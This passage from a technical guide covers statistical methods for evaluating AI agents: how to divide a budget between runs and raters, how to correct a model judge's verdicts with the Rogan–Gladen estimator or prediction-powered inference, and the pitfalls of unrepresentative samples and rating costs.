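With balanced labels, 30 runs are enough to distinguish good agreement from poor agreement, and 100 give a usable estimate. When failures are rare, the evaluator learns almost nothing about agreement from 100 runs. Fleiss and colleagues' more accurate formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.33 instead of ±0.45, but the evaluator would still need more than 700 runs to reach ±0.12.

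Adding extra failures to balance the sample costs less than rating hundreds more ordinary runs, and the evaluator can use a model judge's verdicts to find them. Suppose the judge passes 700 of the 1,000 runs and fails 300, and people rate a random 50 from each group. Each rated run that the judge passed then represents 14 runs, and each one it failed represents 6. The evaluator can still estimate the overall success rate by weighting the ratings by those numbers.

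### More runs or more raters

A team that can afford 200 ratings could have one person rate each of 200 runs or two people rate each of 100. Suppose that raters pass 60% of runs and agree with a kappa of 0.6. If the team averages all the ratings, the success rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 runs and about 9 with 100. The margin is wider with 100 runs because a second rating of the same run mostly repeats the first, so it adds less information than a rating of a new run.

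That favours more runs if the team only wants a success rate. But the team can't measure how much raters disagree if each run has only one rating. Runs may also be expensive. If an agent spends thousands of dollars on a research project, a second rater costs less than a second run.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice for comparisons between two models. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of subjective material, such as toxic comments and offensive language. In the simulation, model A's answers followed the same pattern as people's, while model B's were noisier. They tested which combinations of items and raters could reliably show that A was better, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings.

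*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that more items generally help when the aim is to match the majority verdict, and more raters help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. With a suitable measure, about 1,000 ratings could be enough, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty therefore consider the usual three to five raters too few for many purposes.

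That advice suits a question such as whether an apology was generous enough, but it is excessive for checking whether an agent cancelled an order, since two careful people will nearly always agree on the answer.

The simulation also treated every rating as independent, although most raters label many items and bring the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In a collection of social media comments, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers kept those batches together, comparing models on majority-vote accuracy required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Comparing two similar agents would require more, because the difference in this test was large. The researchers had altered 30% of the worse model's responses at random.

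The rule about majority verdicts also had exceptions. One rating per item worked best for accuracy on the social media comments, but the best design for a set of chatbot conversations used 40.

A team evaluating agents therefore shouldn't give all the runs to one person. If that person is unusually strict, having them rate another 500 runs will make the average score more precise but won't remove the effect of their strictness. Dividing the runs among several people helps their biases cancel out and takes no more rating time, although each new rater needs training.

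### Error-rate correction

A team with a model judge's verdicts on every run and human verdicts on a few can use the human ones to correct the judge. One method works from the judge's two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. The corrected success rate is:

(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

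Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of runs. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The method assumes that the human verdicts are right and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the runs people checked. The two sets of runs can have different success rates.

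The denominator, 0.65 here, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the numerator. With a *J* of 0.65, an error of one point becomes about 1.5 points, and with a *J* of 0.1 it becomes ten.

Correction therefore removes bias but increases uncertainty. If the error rates came from a separate set of 60 successes and 40 failures, and the judge then scored 1,000 new runs, the margin of error on the 62% would be about 11 points. If people instead rated 100 random runs and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 10 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts would not have made the estimate more precise.

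Lee and colleagues calculated that, even with unlimited runs for the judge to score, the correction does better than human ratings alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

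### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't use the judge's error rates. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from human raters' on a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 70% of all 1,000 runs. On a random 100 of them, it passes 72% and people pass 60%, so its pass rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting that from 70% gives an estimate of 58% for all 1,000.

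The estimate is lower than the 60% that people gave because the judge scored the random 100 slightly above average (72% against 70%). The judge's other verdicts correct for some of the luck in drawing the sample.

The main assumption is that the 100 runs are a random sample of the runs the estimate describes. The judge can be inaccurate, and its errors can follow any pattern. The human verdicts have to be right, because the method treats them as the truth.

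How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with people on individual runs. Suppose that, of the 100 runs, it passed 15 that people failed and failed 3 that people passed. The table compares the possible estimates.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, on 1,000 runs | 70% | ±3 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone, on 100 runs | 60% | ±10 points |
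| Error-rate correction | 57% | about ±13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 58% | ±8 points |

The judge alone has the narrowest margin, but its interval, from 67% to 73%, contains none of the other estimates in the table. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than error-rate correction in large samples when both use the same random sample of human verdicts.

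A bad judge can still make the basic version less precise than human ratings alone. A refinement avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as human ratings alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, and the estimate becomes 60 + 0.68 × (70 − 72), or 58.6%.

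With that weight, the 100 human ratings and the judge's 1,000 verdicts together give as much information as about 155 human ratings. The judge in this example agrees with people on 82% of runs, with a kappa of 0.6. A judge that would count as adequate in many papers therefore replaces only about a third of the human work. The 55 ratings it saves would take a person about 28 hours. That time is worth about $2,400 at $86 an hour, but at $15 an hour it is worth only $410, which is about what the judge might cost.

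Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned this reasoning into a way to plan a study. The method uses *R*², the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, which is about 0.39 in the example. If a team has a better judge, with an *R*² of 0.7, and the judge scores 2,000 runs, people need to rate only 65 to get the precision of 200 human ratings. Having the judge score more runs would barely reduce that number, because it can't fall below 200 × (1 − *R*²), which is 60.

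Kim also tested whether human raters should concentrate on the kinds of run that the judge scores inaccurately. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 13% when the judge was very accurate on one kind of run and very inaccurate on another (*R*² of 0.8 and 0.1), but by barely 2% when the gap was moderate (0.6 and 0.3). A small team can usually ignore this refinement.

### Unrepresentative samples and new agents

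Suppose the evaluator asks people to rate the 100 shortest runs because those take less time. If the judge is only 4 points too generous on short runs, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 66% instead of 58%. Error-rate correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between short and long runs, and the results of neither method reveal the problem. The same problem arises by accident when the evaluator draws a random sample but the raters run out of time before rating the hardest runs.

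When the agent changes, the two methods can give different results. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 69% of runs from an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, so it overstates the success rate by 9 points. If a better agent succeeds 80% of the time, the judge passes 82% of its runs. Error-rate correction with the old error rates still gives the correct 80%, but subtracting the old 9 points gives 73%. The subtraction is too large because the better agent has fewer failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

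Now suppose the new agent still succeeds only 60% of the time, but its failures are more convincing, so the judge rejects only half of them and passes 77% of all runs. Correcting for the judge's old error rates gives 72%, and subtracting the old 9 points gives 68%. Both methods would show an improvement even though the agent's success rate hasn't changed.

This second kind of change occurs in practice. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is indistinguishable from guessing. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

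So a team needs the 100 human ratings for each agent. It can reuse old ratings only after checking that the judge's errors have stayed the same, and that check also requires new human ratings.

### Whether the expense is worth it

Cheap judges are good enough for some decisions. TensorZero, a company that makes software for developing AI applications, argues in its blog post *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that random errors average out over many runs. A noisy judge can still identify the better agent if that agent gets higher scores on average. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent needs only the ranking, and a wrong choice is easy to reverse.

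The argument holds for random errors and for a bias that affects both versions equally. It fails when the judge favours one version, for example because that version writes more confident closing messages. More runs then make the wrong answer look more certain. Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts from model judges could rank chatbots differently from people's votes, and that correcting the verdicts improved the ranking in such cases.

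Kim accepts that validating a judge once and then relying on it may be adequate when little is at stake, but objects to it for clinical monitoring, mental health safety and regulation, where unnoticed errors have serious consequences.

A rough calculation can often settle whether independent ratings are worth buying. Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 complaints a month and is deciding whether its agent can answer them alone. If it trusts the judge's figure of 70% good replies when the true figure is 58%, it will get 1,200 more bad replies a month than it expects. At $10 each to put right, they would cost $12,000 a month, while 100 hours of expert rating would cost $8,600 once. The same ratings would be a waste of money if the shop were only testing a new greeting.

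The ratings are also worth collecting only if they could change the decision. If the shop requires a success rate of 65%, the judge's verdicts put the agent above that level, but the corrected estimate of 58% puts it below. If the shop would launch at anything above 40%, it can rely on the judge's verdicts alone, unless it suspects a bias of 30 points.

For big projects, rating is often a small part of the total cost. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $633 on average to commission. At $86 an hour, three evaluators spending 11.4 minutes each would cost about $49 per project, or 8% of the average commissioning cost.

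### A minimum for a small team

A small team can get most of the benefit of independent ratings without paying experts to rate 1,000 runs. It should use programmed tests wherever the outcome is a recorded fact, and a model judge from a different family than the agent's for everything else. Two people who did not build the agent, such as colleagues from another department who know the work, should then rate 100 runs that a computer picks at random.

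Both people rate the same 30 runs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and divide the other 70 between them, so each rates 65 runs. At 30 minutes per run, that is 32.5 hours each, or less than a working week. Their combined 65 hours would cost $975 at $15 an hour and about $5,600 at $86.

Using one final verdict per run, the team gets a corrected success rate with a margin of error of about 8 points if its judge is as good as the one in the example. If passes and failures are balanced, the team can estimate kappa to within about 0.2 from the 30 shared runs. That is precise enough to reveal a badly written rubric but not to compare two good ones. The team should publish the rubric, the sampling method and both people's original labels along with the result.

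A team that can spare only two days can have one person rate 30 runs chosen at random from those the judge passed. If all 30 succeeded, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the judge's passes are false. If one failed, the limit rises to about 15%. This check doesn't measure how often the judge rejects good runs, but false passes are usually the worse mistake for a team about to let an agent work unsupervised.
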